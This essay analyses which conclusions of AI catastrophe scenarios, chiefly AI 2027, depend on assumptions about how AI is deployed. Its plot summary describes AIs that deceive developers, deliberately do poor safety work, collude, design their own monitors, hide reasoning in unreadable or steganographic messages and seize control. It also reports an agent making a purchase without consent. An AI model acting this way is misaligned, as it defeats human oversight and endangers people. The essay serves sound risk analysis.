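# Testing which AI catastrophe scenario conclusions depend on assumptions about how AI is deployed

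## Narrative AI forecasts and what is meant by deployment architecture

A narrative AI forecast is a dated, step-by-step story about the future of advanced AI that its writers offer as both an illustration and a prediction. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its models take over AI research and then surpass humans at everything else. The story has two endings, and humanity dies out in one of them.

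Anyone writing an AI catastrophe story must decide how many separately trained models exist, whether copies of a model share a memory, who checks the AI systems' work, and what the systems may do without asking. Writers can settle all of this in a sentence or two, because the plot needs only one arrangement. But the ending may depend on that arrangement. Which of the story's conclusions would still hold under a different one?

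### Stories, probabilities and planning scenarios

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which participants role-play a crisis) and on comments from over 100 people. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they also call the result one of many possible futures. These statements are compatible. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, has about a 35% chance of coming true in full, but it could still be likelier than any other story of the same length. A real scenario has far more than ten steps, so nobody should expect the full sequence to happen.

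The writers thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

Stories this concrete are fairly rare. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to allow an estimate of its economic cost.

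A probability forecast gives much less detail than a narrative one. It assigns a number to an event, such as a 30% chance that some AI system passes a given test by the end of 2028. Anyone can score it later or compare it with someone else's number, but it doesn't explain how the event would come about, so a reader who doubts the reasoning has no specific step to dispute. A narrative forecast lays out the steps, but it's often unclear how confident the writers are in each one. It can still be partly scored. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published a grading of its 2025 predictions in February 2026.

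Planning scenarios come in sets, usually with no claim about which one will happen. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, describes five futures, from a slowdown to a take-off, for civil servants to test policies against, and gives no likelihoods. For the first edition, in 2023, the office picked five uncertain factors and set two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. Staff discarded the combinations whose outcomes were inconsistent, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the final five. The new edition has six factors, two of which touch on deployment: how concentrated frontier development will be, and how much autonomy people will grant to AI. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also varies concentration, placing its five scenarios on a chart of the speed of AI progress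 against the concentration of development.

Some documents are harder to classify. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* offers three projections that look like planning scenarios, but it gives them odds for the next 36 months: 5% for a plateau, 50% for a continued pace and 45% for an accelerated one. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a long and detailed story in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, but its writers call it a recommendation, not a prediction. A story with dates and detail is therefore a forecast only if its writers also present it as their best guess.

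Planners who refuse to give probabilities usually do so because they think they face deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities to put into it. A dice game is uncertain, but not deeply, because everyone agrees on the odds. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the possible outcomes. AI fits this description well. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, points to a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record at prediction) debated existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups' estimates on AI did not converge. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions, policy advice that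 relies on predictions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. This is a stronger reason to avoid relying on a single forecast than to avoid writing one, since people writing a detailed story have to commit to assumptions they might otherwise have left vague.

### Six questions about deployment

Deployment architecture is the arrangement of AI systems in use. Six questions cover most of it.

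A lineage is all the copies and fine-tuned versions that descend from one trained model (fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to some task). Suppose a bank uses one AI product to write payment software and another to look for fraud. If both vendors fine-tuned the same underlying model, the bank has two products but one lineage, and a flaw from the original training may be in both. The number of lineages can't be found by counting companies, because one developer can train several unrelated models and a hundred firms can rent the same one. Some cases are unclear, such as a new model that learned largely from an older model's output, so anyone who counts lineages has to say how they treat them.

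Deployment architecture includes whether copies of a model can share memory or messages that people cannot read. A thousand copies of a customer-service assistant might each start every conversation with no memory of earlier ones, or they might all write to a shared notebook, so that what one copy learns on Monday is available to the rest on Tuesday. A supervisor could read the notebook if it were in plain English, but would learn little from it if it consisted of long lists of numbers that only the model can interpret.

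When an AI proposes a change to a program, the reviewer could be a human engineer, a model from another lineage, another copy of the same model, or nobody. A review step can also be weaker in practice than in design. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had only told it to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained the agent to get consent before buying things, but this human check failed because it depended on the agent asking.

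Deployment architecture includes the permissions an AI system has. A system with access to a social media site may be allowed to read posts but not publish them. Permission to open cloud computing accounts and manage their passwords gives a system much more power, because it could use that permission to give itself more resources.

Deployment architecture includes whether a model runs inside the developer or with customers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its model Agent-1 for internal AI research before releasing it to the public. During that period, nearly all the people best placed to notice odd behaviour work for the company, and the model is helping to build its own successors. An identical copy that does the accounts for a furniture maker is in a very different position.

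One question is whether the AI is a single goal-directed agent or a set of bounded services. A firm could tell one AI to increase sales and let it act on its own. Or it could use one service to forecast demand and another to draft adverts, with an employee deciding what to do with the results. This question is harder than the others because it isn't obvious what it means to break up an agent.

### Taking an agent apart

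In *Decomposing Agency*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas (2024) start from four features they expect an agent to have: goals, the things it tries to achieve; implementation capacity, the ability to act in the world; situational awareness, an understanding of the world relevant to its goals; and planning capacity, the ability to choose actions that further those goals. In their example, someone making tea wants a cup, has hands and legs, knows where the kettle is, and works out that the next move is to go downstairs and put it on.

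A person can supply goals, awareness, planning and action alone, but people often divide these parts among themselves. Someone who consults a coach gets help only with planning, and still sets their own goals and acts on them. A doctor who runs tests and prescribes home treatment supplies awareness and a plan, while the patient supplies the goal and takes the pills. An employee who builds a website to a brief solves many problems without knowing all the firm's reasons for wanting the site. Software can also supply some of these parts. Google Maps, for example, plans a route to a destination the user chooses. Scaffolding is the software and data formats that connect the parts by carrying information between them.

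The most important distinction for catastrophe arguments is between planning and having goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument for existential risk from AI as starting from the premises that transformative AI will be agentic and strategically aware, before moving on to systems that seek power and disempower humanity. If the most capable systems could plan but had no goals, this argument would fail at the start, though other dangers would remain, such as a human with bad goals using an excellent planner.

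Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, who took much of their inspiration from Eric Drexler's work on AI as a collection of services, think the split is entirely possible in the abstract, since people can work out how they would break into a house without wanting to do it. But they concede that in practice developers may find it difficult to build a strong general-purpose planner without accidentally including some goal-directedness, and that a planner with ulterior motives could distort the plans it hands over. Moving context between separate parts also adds overhead, which may favour agents built as a single system. About a year later, one of the two wrote that the essay raises many more questions than it answers. That seems fair, because the essay provides good vocabulary for the sixth question but doesn't estimate which answer is more likely.

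### Separating the deployment from the model

Most of these questions concern things outside the trained model, which is why it makes sense to study them separately. Stix and colleagues draw the line like this. A system's intrinsic factors are its capabilities (what it can do under ideal conditions) and its propensities (what it tends to do in real use). The extrinsic factors are:

- deployment context, the combination of a use case and the environment around it;
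- affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to the system;
- permissions, its authorisations to use its capabilities through those affordances.

They concentrate on the extrinsic factors because a ministry can decide what a system may access even while researchers disagree about which capabilities would let an AI cause a loss of control, what smaller abilities make up those capabilities, and at what level they become dangerous.

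Their military example shows that risk can change even when the model stays the same. An AI that transliterates archive documents for an army and an AI in an active targeting system share an environment and could be the same model. Only the targeting system counts as a high-stakes deployment, because a malfunction there is likely to do far more damage, though it is not necessarily more likely to happen.

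The separation is imperfect because the playbook defines a propensity in terms of behaviour under real-world prompts and safety mechanisms, so a new deployment can change what the model tends to do as well as what follows from it. Stix and colleagues also expect that much more capable systems could persuade people to grant them extra permissions, or get around the restrictions in unforeseen ways. A writer then can't simply assume that the deployment stays fixed, because the AI is partly shaping it. Tight permissions also make a system less useful, which gives its owners a lasting financial reason to loosen them. We can learn about the future from a safer deployment only if people would plausibly adopt it and keep it.

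### Load-bearing premises

The idea of a load-bearing assumption comes from strategic planning, particularly military planning. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar uses the term for the assumptions that a plan's success depends on most, and calls an assumption vulnerable if future events could well overturn it. His running example is a plan for a romantic dinner, which depends on the other person being free on Friday. That assumption is much more vulnerable for a first date than for a spouse's birthday. The most dangerous assumptions are those the planner makes without noticing, such as that the guest likes seafood.

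Dewar's definition is about plans and needs adjusting for a forecast, where conclusions are at stake. An assumption is a load-bearing premise if replacing it with a plausible alternative, alone or together with other assumptions, changes a stated conclusion. The plausibility requirement replaces Dewar's vulnerability criterion. It excludes assumptions that many conclusions depend on but that are not worth testing, such as the sun rising tomorrow. The conclusion must be stated because a catastrophe story supports at least four, about whether catastrophe happens, by which route, when, and which policy would help.

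A premise can affect some of a scenario's conclusions and not others. Suppose a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) has permission to use the internet. In March it copies itself to outside servers, and from there it causes a disaster. Without that permission, the model instead persuades an employee to carry its files out of the building, which takes until May, and the same disaster follows. Removing the permission delays the catastrophe a little and completely changes the route. It also changes which policy is worth backing. Network controls make sense if the model has internet access, and rules against one person removing data alone make sense if it doesn't. The scenario is therefore "robust to permissions" only in its conclusion that a catastrophe happens.

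The phrase "together with others" covers premises that affect a conclusion only in combination. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives an example. In the scenario, the best open-source models trail the leading companies by a year or two, and the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates AI research, also takes a year or two. When the leaders pass human level, the open models are only somewhat better than those of 2025, so they don't constrain anyone. If the explosion took ten years with the same lag, the open models would be much closer to the leaders at the critical point, so the effect of the lag depends on the speed of the explosion. Convergence Analysis gives a similar example about preferences. AGI in 20 years may sound better than AGI in five, but sooner might be better if alignment turned out to be easy.

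Testing assumptions one at a time can miss these joint effects. Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law by Hua and Belfield, who considered nearly all of their five factors separately because the 486 possible combinations were too many to reason through. The six deployment questions produce 64 combinations if each has two possible answers and 729 if each has three, even without varying the speed of AI progress or the difficulty of alignment. Writing 729 versions of a scenario as long as *AI 2027* is impractical, but a computer can run a simple model that many times in moments. Scenario discovery then searches the results for simple combinations of assumptions under which a given outcome occurs.

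## Where AI 2027 depends on how its AIs are deployed

Varying a scenario's deployment assumptions requires identifying them first. *AI 2027* is well suited to this because it gives numbers for almost everything, down to how many copies of each model are running and how fast they think. It also defends many of its choices in footnotes.

The team wrote the race ending first, by asking at each point what would most plausibly happen next. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that for the slowdown ending, they assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that could plausibly produce it. They had no time to write a second story from scratch. So the race ending is their forecast, while the slowdown ending describes what would have to go differently for the outcome to be acceptable.

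*AI 2027* presents its scenario as the writers' best guess, and they admit in the foreword that much of it is guesswork. In an introduction reposted by the forum user Manuel, Kokotajlo hopes that the story will "rhyme with reality". The scenario mostly extends existing trends through the end of 2026. During 2027 the AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, and the writers think this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. They compare forecasting events from October 2027 onward to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Nearly all the important deployment decisions fall in 2027 or later, the period the writers are least sure about.

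### From Agent-2 to the race ending

In January 2027, OpenBrain updates its model Agent-2 every day with new training. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to install copies of itself on other servers and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it. Only the immediate team, company leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and some Chinese spies know what the model can do.

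China steals Agent-2 in February. The thieves use an insider's administrator access to take about 4% of the model file from each of roughly 25 servers, and they finish in under two hours. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, can now run and fine-tune Agent-2 itself, so for a while both sides of the arms race use models from the same lineage.

Thousands of Agent-2 copies help develop Agent-3, which arrives in March. Earlier models reason by writing text, and each word or piece of a word carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 instead passes long lists of numbers back to itself, which could carry over 1,000 times as much. AI 2027 calls this neuralese. Agent-3's long-term memory has the same form, and all the agents working for one company or on one type of job can share a memory bank. People can't read any of this directly. OpenBrain uses about 6% of its computing power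 to run 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed.

Humans need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one day, so Agent-2 does much of the checking. By June there are 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and most of the human staff can't contribute anything useful. In July OpenBrain gives outside evaluators one week with a smaller version, then sells it to the public. OpenBrain keeps the full Agent-3 inside the company.

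Agent-4, the September model, starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through much more training. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed, which gives them about a year of working time each week. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing AI research and gain influence, and it will deceive the company to pursue them. It secretly does bad work on the safety research that might expose it and plans to make its successor loyal to itself, while also running OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

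While checking Agent-4's work, Agent-3 finds evidence against it. Agent-4 gets better at some safety tasks when testers add random noise to it, as if the noise were disrupting an effort to do badly. Probes of its internal workings also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover at odd moments. The evidence is inconclusive, and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

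In November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, and OpenBrain runs 400,000 copies of it with a global memory bank. Agents 2, 3 and 4 monitor Agent-5, but Agents 2 and 3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with Agent-5, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. The committee gives Agent-5 more and more autonomy. By mid-2028 it completely controls OpenBrain's computing power, advises most of the government, and is on sale to the public.

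DeepCent-2, Agent-5's Chinese counterpart, is also misaligned, and the two secretly agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they persuade both countries to replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, as part of a peace treaty. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Each of these events depends on a premise about how the AIs are deployed. AI 2027 argues for some of these premises, in the main text or the notes, and states others without argument.

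| Event | Deployment premise | Plausible alternative | Effect on the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| China steals Agent-2 | Argued: fast connections out of the data centres stay open, and insiders have administrator access | OpenBrain closes many of these connections before the theft, as it later does to protect Agent-3 | DeepCent stays further behind, so OpenBrain can better afford to pause in October |
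| Agent-3 starts work | Argued: copies think in neuralese and share memory | The models still reason in readable English | Agent-2 and the staff can see much of what Agent-3 is planning |
| Agent-3 passes most of its safety tests | Stated: the reviewers are OpenBrain's older models and a few people | OpenBrain trains a second strong model separately and uses it as a reviewer | The reviewer may catch Agent-3's dishonesty before Agent-4 starts as a copy of it |
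| OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to build Agent-4 | Argued: the best models do internal research and outsiders don't see them | Outside testers get full access before internal use begins | More people look for faults, and Agent-4 arrives later |
| Agent-4 sabotages safety research | Argued: 300,000 copies behave as one agent | Copies have separate memories and exchange only readable messages | Each copy can still do bad work, but they struggle to keep their lies consistent |
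| Agent-4 guards the network | Argued: it is the best hacker available and China is a serious threat | Agent-3 and human staff run security | The committee can shut Agent-4 down with less disruption |
| The committee keeps Agent-4 | Argued: theft and spying have left DeepCent two months behind | DeepCent is nine months behind | A pause of a few months no longer gives up the lead |
| Agent-4 builds Agent-5 | Argued: almost all of OpenBrain's research now depends on Agent-4 | Agent-3 designs the next model, as the safety team wants | The next model is weaker, but Agent-4 has not made it loyal to itself |
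| Agent-5 gains control of OpenBrain | Stated: one collective does every job, under monitoring it helped to design | Separate systems with narrow permissions handle research, security and government advice | No single system can steer every decision, so a deal with DeepCent-2 is harder to carry out |
| Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 make a deal | Stated: one AI speaks for each country | Each country has several strong AIs from different lineages | More AIs have to agree to Consensus-1, and any of them could warn people |

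### How well the writers defend these premises

The slowdown ending depicts a few of these alternatives. *AI 2027* comments directly on readable reasoning, saying that if the AIs that first automate research still think in mostly faithful English, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". The other effects are inferences from the plot, and some are shaky. For instance, an independent reviewer may not be available. The trailing American companies don't approach OpenBrain's January model until July, so a reviewer as strong as Agent-3 would have to come from OpenBrain itself, at great expense.

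One of the more carefully defended premises is that Agent-4's copies behave as one agent. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that the copies are much more alike than the people in any human organisation, and have far weaker factions. Individual copies don't care about being shut down, because shutdowns are a routine part of research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and grow, much as companies and bureaucracies do. This is a reasonable account of how the copies would work together on ordinary projects, but it's less convincing for a conspiracy, which a few copies could ruin by reporting it.

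AI 2027 also explains why Agent-4 doesn't escape. An escape would probably be discovered eventually, whereas a model that stays and behaves well gets to design its successor. AI 2027 concedes that this reasoning could be wrong, because making a successor loyal might be difficult, OpenBrain might respond weakly to an escape while it is in a race, and copies outside the data centre could act without human approval. If the reasoning is right, stopping the model from copying itself out of the data centre wouldn't prevent this particular catastrophe, since Agent-4 doesn't need to leave.

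AI 2027 offers little or no defence of its other premises. One footnote sets OpenBrain's monitoring budget at 1% of its computing power, without explaining why. With a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4, the company could check a tenth of the individual steps in Agent-4's computation. By the same arithmetic, 10% would be enough to check every step, which seems feasible for a company that thinks its AI may be plotting against it. More checking might not help much, though, if the monitor can't interpret the steps it checks.

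AI 2027 also includes surprisingly little about the other American companies in its race ending. They have strong AIs in July 2027 and nobody shuts them down, but they then play no further part in the story. A possible defense is that a company six months behind is irrelevant when OpenBrain makes a year of progress every week. That defense depends on the speed of the intelligence explosion, so the number of AI lineages that matter doesn't depend only on assumptions about deployment.

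The AI 2027 team considered whether some of its assumptions were necessary. They say the plot might still work without neuralese if models learned an efficient artificial language or hid messages in innocent-looking English. The plot therefore depends on people being unable to tell what the AIs are thinking or saying to each other, whether or not the AIs use neuralese. The team also says the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Co-author Scott Alexander agrees in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that ruling out superhuman persuasion wouldn't change much.

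AI 2027 considers it very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4. In that case there would be no leaked memo and no vote in October, and Agent-4 would go on to build Agent-5 much as it does in the race ending. Only the slowdown ending requires Agent-4 to be caught.

These are useful checks, but the writers made them by judgement and mostly one assumption at a time.

### The two endings as a test

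Both endings start from the same leaked memo and the same committee, so comparing them looks like a way to find out which premises matter. The trouble is how much else changes. In the slowdown ending:

- The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.
- OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank, so Agent-4's copies have to send each other English messages on Slack, and weaker models read all of them.
- Several dozen outside alignment researchers join the project, about five times the previous expertise, and hundreds more follow by January 2028.
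- The researchers train a lie detector on lies found in the Slack messages and run it on Agent-4's earlier statements. They also question older, isolated versions of Agent-4, and together this gives them enough evidence to shut it down.
- OpenBrain goes back to Agent-2's basic training and builds Safer-1, which has no neuralese. Other software rewords its thoughts to break up hidden codes, and on large tasks separate copies make, explain and carry out the plan.
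- Research slows down. Agent-4 could multiply its speed by 70 and Safer-1 manages only 20, so DeepCent catches up.
- The President closes the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%.
- A larger committee of executives and officials has to approve changes to the AIs' written rules, and its members can read the logs of each other's conversations with the models.
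- The researchers find a training method that gives the next model, Safer-2, the goals they intended.
- A later model, Safer-4, tells the White House about DeepCent-2's secret offer of a deal, and the resulting treaty leaves humans in charge.

The two endings even differ in the number of Agent-4 copies at about the same date, with 300,000 in the race ending and half a million in the slowdown ending.

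Some of these changes depend on others, since nothing else on the list happens without the vote. But even five independent changes would allow 32 versions of the story, and AI 2027 includes only two. We can't tell from those two whether locking the memory bank would have been enough without the extra researchers, or whether the researchers would have succeeded if Agent-4's copies could still coordinate. The writers also chose the changes because they expected them to lead to a good outcome. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how deployment would affect the outcome, though it is good evidence of what the writers believe about deployment.

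Two of the co-authors emphasise different changes. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that OpenBrain survives by giving up its lead to do a lot of safety research. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander puts more weight on the companies' decision to accept weaker models, stick with English and read what the AIs tell each other, which keeps the AIs from coordinating a plot. They could both be right, since OpenBrain can accept a weaker, readable model only because it has a lead to give up and can take over its competitors' computing power. If so, its survival depends on both readable reasoning and the size of the lead.

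The endings also differ in luck. Kokotajlo says that humanity gets quite lucky in the slowdown ending, and an expert in the video that 80,000 Hours played before the interview thought the easy success of alignment looked like a fantasy. If the new training method had failed, OpenBrain would have had a misaligned model that it could read and more or less control, and a Chinese competitor of equal strength. AI 2027 doesn't explore this case, which would have separated the effect of better oversight from that of solving alignment.

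In one episode, AI 2027 comes close to separating the effect of common origin from that of communication. When researchers question isolated versions of Agent-4, every version gives the same excuse, that its research is too complicated for humans to understand, but the versions contradict each other on follow-up questions. AI 2027 therefore implies that copies from one lineage can settle on the same simple lie independently, but need to communicate to agree on a detailed one. This suggests that models of the scenario should treat common origin and shared memory as separate assumptions.

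Comparing the two endings can't show whether more lineages would make the world safer, because neither ending adds any and the happier one removes five American competitors. The writers explicitly don't recommend the slowdown ending, though a reader who took it as advice might conclude that governments should merge AI companies. Their 2026 proposal for delaying superintelligence would spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

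### Ten minds

The conclusion that very few decision-makers control almost everything does hold in both endings. Two AIs, and then one, have that control in the race ending, while a committee of ten to twenty people with an obedient superintelligence has it in the slowdown ending.

Kokotajlo gave a more general version of this argument in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that whoever controls all the AIs of the future won't need humans. If one to five companies each have one to three top AIs running as a million copies, "basically 10 minds" get to decide almost everything. He added that nobody can currently choose those minds' values, because nobody knows how to specify them.

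Multiplying his ranges gives between one and 15 minds, so ten is towards the upper end. The exact number hardly matters, because even with 100 companies there might be 300 such minds, which is still a tiny group to be running the world. The argument depends much more on what counts as a mind. If a million copies with separate memories and different instructions developed different aims, counting models would badly understate the number of independent decision-makers. The argument would also fail if the top AIs only did limited jobs for people who kept the real authority.

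The argument is also about concentration of power, and getting from there to extinction takes a further step. Ten AIs could compete, monitor each other, or divide into camps with different human allies. In *AI 2027*, the two remaining AIs make a deal. Critics who doubt that AIs would cooperate so readily dispute that step.

### Candidate load-bearing premises

These premises look worth testing, along with the conclusion that each supports:

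- **People can't read what the AIs think or tell each other.** This supports the conclusion that a catastrophe happens, because OpenBrain never gets clear enough evidence to stop Agent-4.
- **Copies of one model behave as a single agent.** This supports both the catastrophe and the concentration of power in about ten minds.
- **The closest competitor is only two months behind.** This supports the decision to keep using Agent-4, and so the timing of the takeover. Its effect probably depends on how much a readable model would slow OpenBrain down.
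- **A suspected model guards the network and designs its successor.** This supports the route, in which the AI gains power through promotion and has no need to escape.
- **The best models work inside the company long before outsiders see them.** This supports a policy conclusion, Kokotajlo's case for making companies tell the public what their internal models can do.
- **Each country has one AI that matters.** This supports the last step to extinction, since two AIs can settle their differences more easily than twenty.

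## Catastrophe arguments that assume other kinds of deployment

*AI 2027* reaches extinction through a few AIs, each running as a huge number of coordinated copies. Other writers assume very different deployments, such as thousands of narrow services or an economy full of competing automated companies, and many of them still expect a catastrophe. Their arguments offer an easy way to test the premises, because if catastrophe still follows without coordinated copies, that conclusion doesn't depend on them.

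### Superintelligence as a set of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticizes researchers for usually picturing advanced AI as a mind pursuing goals. His alternative is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task. He illustrates how capable a bounded system could be with a translation service that knows an enormous amount about the world and outperforms every human translator, but still only translates text.

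His argument that services could reach superintelligence runs roughly like this:

1. AI companies automate the tasks that make up AI research, a few at a time.
2. Each automated task speeds up work on the next tool, so progress accelerates even though no system is rewriting itself.
3. Eventually the development of new services becomes a service too, and people can get a system for nearly any task they can describe.
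4. Anyone who later builds a self-improving agent releases it into a world that already has superintelligent-level tools, some of which can help to contain it.

In this intelligence explosion, many separate systems do the research and people set the goals, with no equivalent of Agent-4 from *AI 2027*. Drexler also thinks collusion between AIs is fragile and easy to disrupt, which contradicts the *AI 2027* premise that Agent-4's copies act together even in a conspiracy.

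A takeover by one superintelligent agent is no longer the default outcome in this world, but he doesn't conclude that the world is safe. Services could help people build dangerous agents, give bad actors new abilities, or lead to addictive products. He also says researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Critics reply that people will build agents anyway, because agents are worth money. Someone who wants to get rich would rather tell one AI to make money than manage many separate services, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts similar pressure in business, where AIs will make faster and better decisions about investments and supply chains, and companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind. Drexler, by contrast,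 sees no compelling value in general-purpose agents and little competitive reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. He argues that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, so their oversight needn't slow it down.

Drexler's answer is convincing for research, where people can usually take an extra day to check a design. It's much weaker for high-speed trading or air defence, where most of a system's value comes from its speed. He accepts that applications which act directly on the world raise different concerns from basic research, so the disagreement is partly about how much of the economy allows time for such checks.

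The other common reply is that CAIS suggests many separately built components, but today's chatbots run on a handful of general models. The translator, the coding assistant and the legal adviser are often copies of one model with different instructions. Critics say this is much closer to the old picture of a single AI, since the copies share their training and most of their values, and have no obvious reason to split into factions. Defenders of CAIS say that a million copies doing separate jobs with no contact between them aren't acting as one agent, and that a general model can fill a narrow role, just as a capable human assistant can.

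The two sides are answering different questions about deployment. The critics are right that there are few model lineages, but as the defenders point out, copies of a model need not communicate or share a goal. Having few lineages does weaken one CAIS safeguard, competing services checking each other's work, because a checker that runs on the same model as the system it checks may share its blind spots.

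### Loss of control without a conspiracy

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two scenarios in which AIs work throughout the economy and no human or AI is in charge of all of them.

"What Failure Looks Like", by Paul Christiano, describes a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". In this scenario, AI makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure quickly. It's easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help them work out whom to support. As AI gets stronger, police forces hide their failures, companies manipulate their customers, and advisers convince investors that their money is changing the world when it isn't. People patch these problems until the work becomes too complicated for them, then hand it to AI too, with another easy-to-measure target. Countries that try to slow this down fall behind economically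 and militarily. There may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the "going out with a bang" scenario, training happens to produce some AIs that want influence. They perform well because that helps them gain influence, so developers keep them. They behave well until society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Then a war or a cyberattack causes a few failures. Other AIs stop cooperating because they now care more about their position after the collapse, and people never regain control. The AIs don't need to agree on a plan because their incentives all change in the same way at the same time.

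Christiano says the concern is the same whether the reasoning happens inside a single computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Building a system out of parts that engineers understand might prevent influence-seeking from appearing, but once it has appeared, a messy distributed world gives it more opportunities. Splitting up an AI could therefore help early on and do harm later, which a model with one fixed "safety benefit of modularity" would not capture.

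In the comments, Wei Dai questions whether such a world would stay distributed. AIs don't have the trouble coordinating that human organisations do, so AI-run companies could merge far more easily than human ones. Some governments would forbid this, but others, seeking an advantage, might allow mergers until one AI controlled a whole economy and turned on everyone else. Christiano thinks this would make his scenario worse without changing its broad outline. That is a fair defence of his conclusion, but Wei Dai's point is still a problem for anyone who treats the number of AIs as a fixed input.

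Carl Shulman objects that readers come away thinking these stories involve no robot armies. By the end of both stories, any effective army is robotic, and humans couldn't retake control even if they united. So both still depend on people having let AI run the security forces.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) goes further, describing scenarios in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI is the cause ("multipolar" means that several powerful actors exist at once). In one, companies automate their management and production, and trade more and more with each other until they no longer need anyone outside the network. As they maximise output, they eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

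Critch blames "robust agent-agnostic processes", which he defines as processes that hardly depend on which agents carry out which parts, such as wars and economies. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says we should explain such a failure by looking at the structure of the market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, before looking at what any particular firm did. If this is right, replacing one AI with another from a different lineage would make almost no difference, because the replacement would face the same pressures.

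It is hard to explain why loyal AIs would take part in Critch's extinction story. A company whose AIs truly serve its shareholders could automate everything, compete as hard as anyone, and pay out the profits, but it would seem to have no reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. The best explanation is that each company gets the full benefit of its own production but suffers only a small part of the damage, so a company that stops polluting loses business and barely improves the air. But this is the ordinary economics of pollution, which governments do sometimes deal with. The story therefore also depends on governments failing, and a different set of AIs might well affect whether they do.

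### Disempowerment by obedient AIs

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI does as it's told, with no power-seeking, secret communication or sudden jump in ability. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because these systems need people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and labour receives roughly 60% of GDP. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who could refuse to shoot.

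AI removes companies' and states' needs for people one at a time. Companies replace workers to stay competitive, so people earn less and have less influence as consumers. The state gets its taxes from AI profits and starts to resemble an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because its money comes from somewhere else. Automated police and armies don't refuse orders, and they could predict a protest and stop it before it starts. Each loss makes the next one harder to resist, because companies with more money can lobby for laws and fund culture that favor them.

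An obvious fix for one problem can create another. If the state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, this solves the economic problem, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their say over the future. In the harsher one, AIs outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe in both cases, and say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough to prevent it.

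*AI 2027* depends on AI reasoning that people can't read and on copies that conspire. This argument depends on neither, but it still assumes that people will let AI do nearly every job that currently gives them leverage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent, and leaves open how competent the AIs have to be. On that account, much of the work of prevention shifts from the developer to managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

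Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, says that gradual catastrophe scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be strange given how often people have resisted, regulated or redirected new technology. He expects events to branch and sometimes reverse as people react to AI, or even to the prospect of it.

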